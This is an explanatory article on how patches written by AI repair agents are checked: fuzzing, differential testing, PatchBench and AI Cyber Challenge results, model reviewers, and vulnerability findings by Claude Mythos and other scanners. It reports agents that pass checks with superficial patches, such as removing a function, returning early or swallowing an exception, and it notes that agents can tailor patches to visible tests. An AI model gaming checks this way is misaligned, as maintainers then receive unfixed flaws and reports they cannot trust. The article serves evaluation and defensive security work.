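Both fuzzers ran on the unpatched program, which contains no comparison with `q7Zx`, so neither could have gotten that prefix from the code. Fuzzing the patched program can find faults in the patch's own code. This takes one more build and some minutes of computing for each candidate. In one challenge, Wireshark took about eight minutes to build, according to Zhang and colleagues. Someone also has to sort the crashes. If an input crashes the patched program but not the original, the patch probably introduced a fault. If it crashes both, the repair may be incomplete, or the fuzzer may have found an unrelated old flaw, in which case rejecting the patch would be a mistake.

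The finalists' results can't show how much this fuzzing helps. Shellphish, which had the perfect record on eleven patches, fuzzed its patched programs, but so did Fuzzing Brain, which had the lowest accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of each check by rerunning the systems with that check switched off.

### Comparing what two versions do

Unlike extra PoVs, differential testing can expose a patch that makes the program give wrong answers without crashing. It runs the patched program and a second version on the same inputs and reports any difference in behavior. The second version may be the original program or one with a trusted repair, called the reference fix.

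Meta (2025) built this check into AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of real C and C++ flaws that fuzzers found, each paired with the developers' own fix. AutoPatchBench fuzzes the patched program, then compares its internal state with that of the developers' fixed version. It separately reports the share of patches that a model managed to generate, that passed fuzzing, and that also passed the comparison.

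Shen and colleagues argue that one undirected fuzzing run rarely produces more PoVs for the flaw in question. They also object to comparing the state inside individual functions, because two correct programs can reach the same answer in different ways. For example, a patch that checks the length of a name before calling `read_name` would leave that function in a different state from one that checks inside it, so the comparison might reject a correct patch.

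PatchBench compares the program's final output instead. Its authors wrote or cleaned up a reference fix for every flaw by hand. They then collected harmless inputs, meaning inputs that caused no sanitizer error in either the vulnerable program or the one with the reference fix. A patch passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It stops every PoV in the collection.
2. It causes no sanitizer error on the harmless inputs.
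3. Its output on those inputs matches the output of the reference version.
4. It passes every project test that the reference version passes.

To avoid blaming a patch for random variation, the authors ran the reference version three times and dropped any input whose output changed between runs.

To make the tasks hard, PatchBench includes only flaws whose proper repair lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so an agent that patches the place of the crash will usually fail. It also places each flaw in a newer version of its project, with the surrounding code rewritten, because models may have seen the published fix in training. On an older benchmark, SEC-bench, an average of 25% of three agents' patches closely resembled the developers' fixes. Resemblance doesn't prove memorisation, since some flaws, such as a missing length check, have few natural repairs, but on PatchBench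 the share fell to nearly zero.

Shen and colleagues tested eleven agents, including the systems of the top three teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, which they ran on newer models than in the contest. This table shows results for seven of the agents and the average for all eleven.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoV | Stopped every PoV | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
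| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's system, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Trail of Bits' system, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Theori's system, GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

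Checking patches against a single PoV also ranks agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 looks much better than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash on this check, but it solved slightly fewer tasks.

Codex's percentages are based on 207 patches that stopped the original PoV. The extra PoVs eliminated 33 of them, and the other checks eliminated 48 more, leaving 126. A manual review of patches that had passed every check found that 7.1% of Codex's, or about nine, still left part of the cause in place. So about 43% of the patches that stopped the original PoV were wrong, compared with 7% of those that passed every check.

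These rates differ from the 20 to 40% in Team Atlanta's experiment, but the two are not comparable because the PatchBench tasks are harder and the 207 patches had not yet been run against any project tests.

Comparing outputs caught eighteen Codex patches that had passed every other check, and all eighteen proved wrong on manual review. Without the comparison, 144 of Codex's patches would have been accepted, of which about 27 (19%) were wrong. Across all eleven agents, dropping the comparison raised the average share of tasks counted as solved by 8.1 percentage points.

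Raising Codex's spending limit from $5 to $25 per task improved its result only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all eleven agents failed the same 67 tasks.

### When no reference fix exists

Benchmark authors can prepare a reference fix, but a maintainer with a newly found flaw has none. The maintainer can still compare the patched program with the original on inputs that did not crash the original. *DeepDiff* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) develops this approach for memory errors. It searches for harmless inputs that reach the patched code, since other inputs cannot reveal a change. The paper tests one checker that relies on a language model alone and another that also runs the program.

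Comparing a patched program with the original fails when the original already gave wrong answers. Shen and colleagues describe such a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. When a function call has fifteen or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into one array, but in one case it used the wrong limit and left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have.

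An agent patched mruby by checking, at the point of the crash, that the value was an array. This stopped the PoV. But if the first argument is itself an array, it passes the check, and mruby unpacks it as though it were the whole list of arguments. The program then finishes with a wrong answer and no error. The unpatched program gives the same wrong answer, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem. A correct fix to the compiler would change the answer, and the comparison would treat that change as a fault.

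A maintainer also can't judge a patch by how closely its text resembles a known fix. Yuntong Zhang (2024), in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz*, found that patches with high similarity scores could still leave the program crashing on the original input.

### Tests that cover the repaired code

Developers often add tests when they fix a flaw, and these tests can check behaviour that a crash doesn't reveal, such as whether the program rejects an overlong name or truncates it. They are the easiest check to run, but someone has to know the correct behaviour first, and an agent that sees the tests can tailor its patch to pass them.

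The final of the AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough measure of how much good tests help. *PatchIsland* describes the patch-writing part of Team Atlanta's system and reports how its patches fared. The organisers had prepared functionality tests with their planted flaws in mind, and 27 of the 28 plausible patches the system submitted for those flaws were correct. The system also submitted 14 patches for flaws that nobody had planted on purpose, some of them already in the real software and others introduced by accident during the planting. Only 4 of those 14 were correct.

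The paper attributes the difference to missing tests, which is probably part of the reason, but the two groups of flaws also differed in other ways. In one rejected patch, a Java program crashed because of a fault in a library it used to read JSON, a common data format. The agent wrapped the call to the library in a block that caught the error and returned nothing. An ordinary test with valid JSON would have accepted this patch too.

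The paper's count of 11 wrong patches among 42 is also higher than the 6 inaccurate patches among 37 that Zhang and colleagues report for the same team. They leave out duplicates, which could explain the difference of five.

### Several agents and a model that chooses

PatchIsland runs several repair agents because any one of them may fail. A coordinating program first replays each new crash against its existing patches, and ignores the crash if one of those patches prevents it. Otherwise it passes the crash to one of four workers. Each worker tries its agents one after another, and the system accepts the first patch that builds, stops the PoV and passes the tests. Agents that run at the same time use models from different companies, so one company's usage limits can't halt them all.

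Taking the first passing patch favours fast agents, and the developers noticed that some fast agents simply removed a function or returned early. So they put the agents that had most often been right first in the queue. The first agent in the queue produced 91% of the successful patches in their tests.

The organisers later released 92 planted flaws. The two best agents each produced a plausible patch for 84 of them in five runs, and five agents together covered 87, only three more. Combining agents helped more when some of them broke down. In the final, one agent could not start a tool it needed and another hit a usage limit, and other agents finished the work.

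Team Atlanta later tried choosing among the candidate patches instead of taking the first to pass. For each flaw, a coding agent running GPT-5.3 Codex received three to ten patches that had passed the automatic checks, each from a different agent, and picked the one it judged most likely to be correct. The team compared these picks with verdicts that human reviewers had already given. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the picks were correct more often than the patches of any single agent at almost every group size, and tied with the best agent when there were seven or eight candidates. Three candidates generally worked as well as larger groups, at a lower cost.

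A selector cannot help when every candidate is wrong, and the agents tended to fail on the same flaws. For flaws where at least one of the ten agents wrote a wrong patch that passed, an average of more than four did.

In three of the finalists' systems, a model also reviewed patches and could reject them outright. Team Atlanta's system asked a model whether a patch dealt with the root cause and followed the planned repair. Shellphish's system asked whether each patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. Fuzzing Brain's system asked the same questions, but only about patches that had no PoV.

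A reviewer of this kind costs little to run, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30 of 100 passing patches are wrong, and that the model rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. That would leave 12 wrong patches and 63 right ones, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 30% to 16%, but seven right patches would be rejected. The real rates in the contest are unknown because no finalist's results isolate the effect of its model reviewer.

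### Proving a property

A logical proof can cover every input at once. *SoK: Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Hu et al., 2025) describes repair tools that use an SMT solver to do this. Such a solver takes a set of conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or shows that none exist, though it may run out of time. One of the tools, ExtractFix, works out a security condition that the program must meet and uses the solver to check each candidate patch against it.

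For `read_name`, the condition is that no copy exceeds sixteen bytes. To test the patch with the `q7Zx` exception, the solver looks for a message with

size ≥ 1, msg[0] ≤ size − 1, msg[0] > 16, and a name that begins with `q7Zx`.

The solver would quickly find a message that writes too much, such as one containing a seventeen-letter name with that beginning, and the patch would fail. For the correct patch, it would report that no message can write too much. If the exception depended on a cryptographic hash, the solver would probably run out of time. The maintainer would then have no proof, which is a reason to look more closely at the patch.

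The solver would also accept the patch with `>=` and the patch that cuts names short, because both keep every copy within sixteen bytes. Each property needs its own condition, and loops and pointers in real programs can make the formulas too hard to solve. Zhang and colleagues list no formal proofs among the checks for the seven finalists.

A related check that takes less effort is to rerun a code-analysis tool after the repair and see whether its original warning is gone. Hu and colleagues list several repair tools that do this. Because the analysis tool can make mistakes, a patch may remove the warning without fixing the flaw.

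### What human review adds

Most of the error rates above come from people reading the patches. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an expert works out the cause from the crash report and the PoV, then judges whether the patch removes it. According to the paper, these judgements are usually reliable but take too much work for the number of flaws that now need repair.

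Human repairs also contain mistakes. Li, Shezan and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair*, cite a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw fully and 5% adding a new one. Shen and colleagues had to discard some tasks when preparing their reference fixes because the developers' published fix did not remove the cause of the vulnerability. Comparison with an unexamined reference fix can therefore reject a correct patch or accept a wrong one.

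Automatic checks can reduce the number of patches a reviewer has to read, but they don't replace the reading. A reviewer who ran the PatchBench checks on Codex's patches first would have had 126 to read instead of 207, with about nine wrong ones instead of about ninety. This reduction depends on having a reference fix.

### Letting rivals attack the patches

Zhang and colleagues suggest that future contests have systems attack each other's patches. In the 2025 final, rivals had to produce their PoVs without seeing the patches. A system that could read a patch would look for what the patch missed. It would find the `q7Zx` exception by reading the line, and would produce an input that anyone could replay. This would also be closer to real conditions, since attackers can read the patches that open-source projects publish.

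The Cyber Grand Challenge worked this way. In its final, the systems could inspect their rivals' replacement binaries, yet most targets kept full security marks because no rival proved a vulnerability in them. This shows a weakness of the format, since attackers can test patches only as well as their time allows, and every patch a rival submits adds to their work.

Attacking patches also catches only some mistakes. In Team Atlanta's sorting of the wrong patches, about two fifths of the entries treated a symptom or used too weak a check, and an attacker might get past many of these. But the largest group changed or broke normal behaviour, and an attacker has nothing to exploit in a patch that gives an image the wrong edge colours.

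A contest could widen the attack to cover these cases by also rewarding harmless inputs for which a rival's patched program produces different output from a program with the organisers' reference fix. The organisers have reference fixes for the flaws they planted. For flaws that nobody planted, where Team Atlanta's patches did worst, the organisers would have to write a fix afterwards or ask a person to decide which output is correct.

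## Do evidence requirements work outside the competitions?

The systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge searched real projects, so they could also find flaws that nobody had planted. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 48 scored challenges contained no planted flaw and were used only to look for unknown ones. All seven systems found at least one unknown flaw.

### Three counts of the unplanted flaws

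When DARPA named the winners in August 2025, it announced 18 flaws that had not been planted for the competition, six in C projects and twelve in Java projects, and patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. She works for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), which helped report the flaws to maintainers.

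None of the three accounts explains the differences. Timing is probably part of the reason, because DARPA published its figure almost immediately and later corrected another number in the same announcement, the count of planted flaws, from 70 to 63. The rest may come from how the crashes were grouped, since the organisers had no patches of their own to sort these crashes with.

OSTIF chose the security firm Ada Logics to reproduce every flaw before anyone wrote to a project, and Ada Logics reproduced all 27. Some still required no action from the maintainers. Several projects had already changed the code. Apache POI, the Java library for Office files, warns its users to "expect any type of Exception when processing documents", so the project does not count an input that merely causes an exception as a security flaw. Google's OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the 27, but the affected project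 had not yet fixed it.

Woeste gives no total for the fixes that maintainers merged. The number of patches the systems wrote is a poor substitute, because only 4 of the 14 patches that Team Atlanta's system submitted for unplanted flaws were correct. She suggests that future systems read a project's documentation before reporting flaws, to learn which kinds of failure the project treats as security problems.

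### Software without a harness

Ada Logics could replay the crashes because the contest supplied working builds and harnesses. Most software has no harness, and neither did the five challenges that the organisers left unscored. These included the kernel of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, a compact implementation of the internet's basic protocols.

A system can write the missing harness itself, but then it supplies part of the test that judges its own findings. Suppose a system wants to test `register_name`, the function that receives names from `read_name`, and writes this:

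```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    register_name((const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

In the repaired program, `read_name` rejects names longer than sixteen letters before they reach `register_name`. This harness skips `read_name` and may pass `register_name` five hundred letters. If that causes an overflow, the crash reproduces every time and AddressSanitizer reports the correct line, but an attacker could not trigger it in the repaired program.

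Fuzzing Brain, which finished fourth, has run its system on ordinary software since October 2025, using harnesses written by a language model. According to the team's own summary, FuzzingBrain, the system fuzzes each target for 20 hours or more and then puts every crash through four checks. The harness must contain no mistakes, call the function as its authors intended, start from a point that an outsider can reach, and not cross a security boundary that the real program would enforce. Each report includes a small input that triggers the crash, an analysis of the cause, and often a patch.

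By February 2026 the team had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 (69%) and fixed 36 (58%). The team puts its false positives below 5%, which fits those figures only if most of the other 19 reports were still waiting for an answer. The maintainers of BlueZ, the Linux software for Bluetooth, had acknowledged bugs but had not yet fixed any of the five flaws the team reported. The team's count of flaws is also generous. Two of the six findings in the printing system CUPS seem, from the function names, to be mistakes in CUPS's own fuzzing programs, and under DARPA's rules a fault in such a program earned nothing.

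DARPA has tried to fill the same gap with SHERPA, a harness-generating tool that it released along with the first four finalists' systems (DARPA, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*).

### What a search costs

Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, and none used all of either budget. Trail of Bits (2025) lists total spending from $103,300 for Team Atlanta down to about $7,000 for Lacrosse. Its own system found 28 flaws and repaired 19 for $39,600, or about $1,400 per flaw found. DARPA's announcement gives an average of about $152 per "competition task". DARPA must define a task narrowly, since the seven teams' spending averages roughly $1,000 per team for each challenge.

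These sums might seem small to a company but not to a volunteer who maintains a library. Zhang and colleagues note that the finalists' systems ran on clusters of rented machines, while a volunteer needs one that runs cheaply on a single machine. They point to OSS-CRS, which gives the finalists' systems a common interface so that maintainers can run them, singly or together, on software in the OSS-Fuzz format. Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the caching server memcached. Woeste reports that maintainers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more, together 68% of the total.

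That rate is close to Fuzzing Brain's, and both are far higher than the roughly 15% of reports that curl confirms. The comparison overstates the gap, because curl counts only vulnerabilities, whereas Fuzzing Brain's 43 are reports that maintainers acknowledged as real bugs. By that looser standard, 41 of the 45 findings that Anthropic's OSS-Scanner sent to curl would have counted as confirmed.

### Thousands of findings from one model

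The largest test of evidence outside the contests began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), before a finding reached maintainers, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduced the problem and reassessed its severity. The next steps were to check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report.

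By 22 May the model had produced 23,019 suspected flaws in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the serious ones:

| Result of the review | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Valid, but less severe than the model claimed | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not valid | 165 | 9.4% |

The model was right about nine times in ten that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of almost a third of the valid flaws. Anthropic published these figures, which are based on judgements by reviewers it worked with. Maintainers were a separate check, and most had not yet acted. Anthropic's public dashboard, which Openwall (2026) quoted the next day, listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches.

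The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) thought the data looked wrong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. Anthropic said the patch count was low because most reports were still within the 90 days its policy gave maintainers, some projects fixed flaws without announcing it, and volunteers could not keep up. Several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

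The first reason no longer applies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) summarises a count of the dashboard's entries by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. On 2 November the public ledger listed 217 fixed flaws and 4,866 that maintainers had received but not visibly fixed. Even if all 217 fixes had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, about 1,380 of those flaws, less any that Anthropic had since withdrawn or merged, would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. Between September and November the number of fixes rose by 15, while Anthropic added 4,613 entries.

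Garrity also questioned the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic was by then claiming. Of the ledger's 7,349 entries, 28% were either duplicates (1,654) or withdrawn (419). A duplicate describes a real flaw, so Anthropic can fairly leave it out of a false-positive rate. But a maintainer who receives one still has to read it and recognise the repetition.

Owners who can repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanner for companies' own code, customers used a less capable model to patch over 2,100 flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, each finding comes with the model's confidence that the flaw is real, its likely impact, instructions for reproducing it and a proposed patch. However, Anthropic counts patches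 that customers applied, which doesn't show how many removed the cause.

Human review remains the slowest part of the process. By October, Anthropic had about 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed some 6,000 by hand, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings. OSS-Scanner, which Anthropic opened that month, extends this practice by letting maintainers apply for scans and receive the findings directly, with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The project's maintainers, rather than Anthropic's reviewers, then decide whether a bug matters. Anthropic has also put $35 million of credits into open-source security, partly to pay for patching, TNW (2026) reported.

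### When the scanners find nothing

OpenAI launched a security agent named Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed. heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl* reported that Mythos found one vulnerability when curl tried it in May 2026. By that summer, curl was using OpenAI's Codex Security scanner alongside Mythos. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find no more and that Codex Security showed an empty list.

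Within days, a system made by another company, AISLE, found six vulnerabilities in curl that received public CVE identifiers. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) appeared on AISLE's website, and the company has a reason to stress the result. But in November Anthropic's own scanner also found five vulnerabilities in curl, among 45 findings. The two empty lists therefore did not mean that curl had no vulnerabilities left. The seven finalists together had likewise missed nine planted flaws.

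### Proof when nothing crashes

Many serious flaws don't corrupt memory or crash the program. AhnLab's *ProjectGlasswing Disclosure Vulnerability Security Update Advisory (Anthropic)* lists access-control errors, signature bypasses and certificate-verification errors among the flaws that Anthropic disclosed, along with buffer overflows. Some planted flaws in the 2025 final were also of this kind, such as the XML flaw that let a document read files on the server. Java sanitizers can catch those because reading an arbitrary file at an outsider's request is wrong in nearly any program. No such general rule covers one user reading another's file, because whether that is allowed depends on the program.

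Such a flaw could be proved with a test modeled on the Cyber Grand Challenge's secret page. For example, the faulty repair of `read_name` cuts long names to sixteen letters, which matters in a program that uses names to decide who may open which files. The checker would register a sixteen-letter name and store a file under it containing sixteen random bytes. The PoV would then connect as a stranger, register the same name with one more letter, request the file and return the bytes. A blind guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so a correct answer shows that the stranger read the file. AddressSanitizer would report nothing, because cutting the name short causes no memory error.

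When a program sends a file to a stranger, a checker can recognise the flaw only if it has a rule that strangers may not read that file. In a program for publishing documents, the same exchange would show that the program works as intended. For flaws of this sort, somebody has to write down the rule before a machine can recognise a violation.

Cryptographic flaws sometimes come with a ready-made rule. Among the Mythos findings was a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and the model built an exploit that could forge certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to, say, a particular bank's website, and a forged one lets an attacker run a fake site that browsers or other programs accept as genuine. A harness can turn that rule into a crash:

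```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    if (certificate_ok(data, size, test_key)) abort();
    return 0;
}
```

Here `certificate_ok` stands for the library's own check, and `test_key` is the public key of an authority that has never signed anything, so any certificate the library accepts must be a forgery. When that happens, `abort` stops the program, and an ordinary replay can confirm the result. Random mutation would rarely produce such an input, but a person or a model that understands the mistake could write one. The result could still be wrong if the harness's author passed the wrong options to the library, because the check might then accept certificates that it would reject in real use.

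Fuzzing Brain's list includes another flaw with no memory error, in curl's reuse of connections. With some login methods, the server ties a user's identity to the connection. If a program sends a second user's request over the same connection, the server may treat it as coming from the first user. A test server that records which identity it assigned to each request can prove the flaw. Curl has fixed it.

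Configuration mistakes are harder to judge. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to examine 25 open-source projects for settings that weaken each other. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports 162 risky combinations that the software accepted with no error, warning or explanation in its documentation. In 94 of them, a security control stopped working. One pair of settings, which had existed for 21 years, made a server accept connections from anyone when it was supposed to demand a certificate from every client.

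Four projects shared a subtler mistake. An administrator could block a computer by name, such as `bad.example`, but the server could apply the rule only if it looked up the name for each incoming address. With lookups switched off, it compared `bad.example` with a number such as 203.0.113.7, found no match and let the computer in. Anyone can demonstrate this by setting up the server and connecting to it. But someone who knew how the software compared names might reply that the administrator had asked for that. The finding is persuasive because there was no warning or documentation, and a replay cannot show that they were missing.

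Some weaknesses cannot be exploited yet. In OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that ran before login, even when an administrator had excluded the algorithm the code implements. The team reported this as unnecessary exposure rather than a flaw in the code. Such a report can still be checked, because a single input that reaches the code proves it is reachable. OpenSSH 10.5 checked earlier whether the algorithm was allowed, but Claude then found two ways around the check. A client could lie about the type of its key, or reach the signature code through a certificate. The next release put the checks inside the parser and cut the amount of code reachable without logging in to a standard build by about a fifth.

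### A proof can help an attacker too

An input that proves a flaw to a maintainer can also help an attacker exploit it. A crashing input gives the attacker a starting point, and a working certificate forgery is close to a complete attack. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge therefore sent the unplanted flaws to maintainers privately and agreed to keep the details secret until a fix came out or 90 days had passed. DARPA also held back the contest's data until the maintainers had been told.

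Woeste thinks some projects fixed their flaws before the official reports arrived because the teams had already given them the fuzzing harnesses, which found the same flaws again. This helped the maintainers, but anyone with some computing time can use a harness in a public repository to find the same flaws, so publishing one can expose a secret proof within hours.

For each finding it cannot yet publish, Anthropic lists a cryptographic hash of the details on its public dashboard, in what it calls a ledger, and releases the details later. DARPA used the same method in 2016 for its secret phrase. This answers part of Schneier's complaint, because Anthropic cannot later invent an old finding. But a hash does not show that a finding is true, and nobody outside Anthropic can test that until Anthropic releases the details.

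Anthropic has decided to keep its findings secret for less time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) sets out the change, which applies to reports sent from 1 January 2027:

| Time allowed | Old | New |
|---|---|---|
| Before publishing a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Before publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
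| Before asking an outside coordinator to reach a silent maintainer | 30 days | 15 days |
| Between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

The wait still drops to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. It can be longer, by agreement, for flaws in critical infrastructure and those that need a change to an internet standard. The policy does not cover findings that no person has reviewed, so it excludes the reports from OSS-Scanner. Anthropic has not announced a deadline for those reports.

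Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch, well within the new 30-day deadline. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers patched. Including the thousands still open in November would have raised it a great deal, and for those flaws, a working proof could become public under the new deadline before users have a patch. Anthropic is already applying the deadline to overdue serious reports, giving their maintainers 30 more days.

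The argument for the shorter deadline is that secrecy no longer protects anyone for long. If one model can find a flaw, another probably can, and an attacker will not wait for the maintainer to patch it. It is uncertain how often flaws are rediscovered. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, and the 1,654 duplicates in its ledger are consistent with that, although they may only show that its own models keep finding the same flaws. The six curl vulnerabilities that two leading scanners had missed suggest that rediscovery is less common. If most flaws are like those six, a maintainer who needs 60 days to write a careful patch is harmed more by early publication than by the small chance that someone else finds the flaw first.
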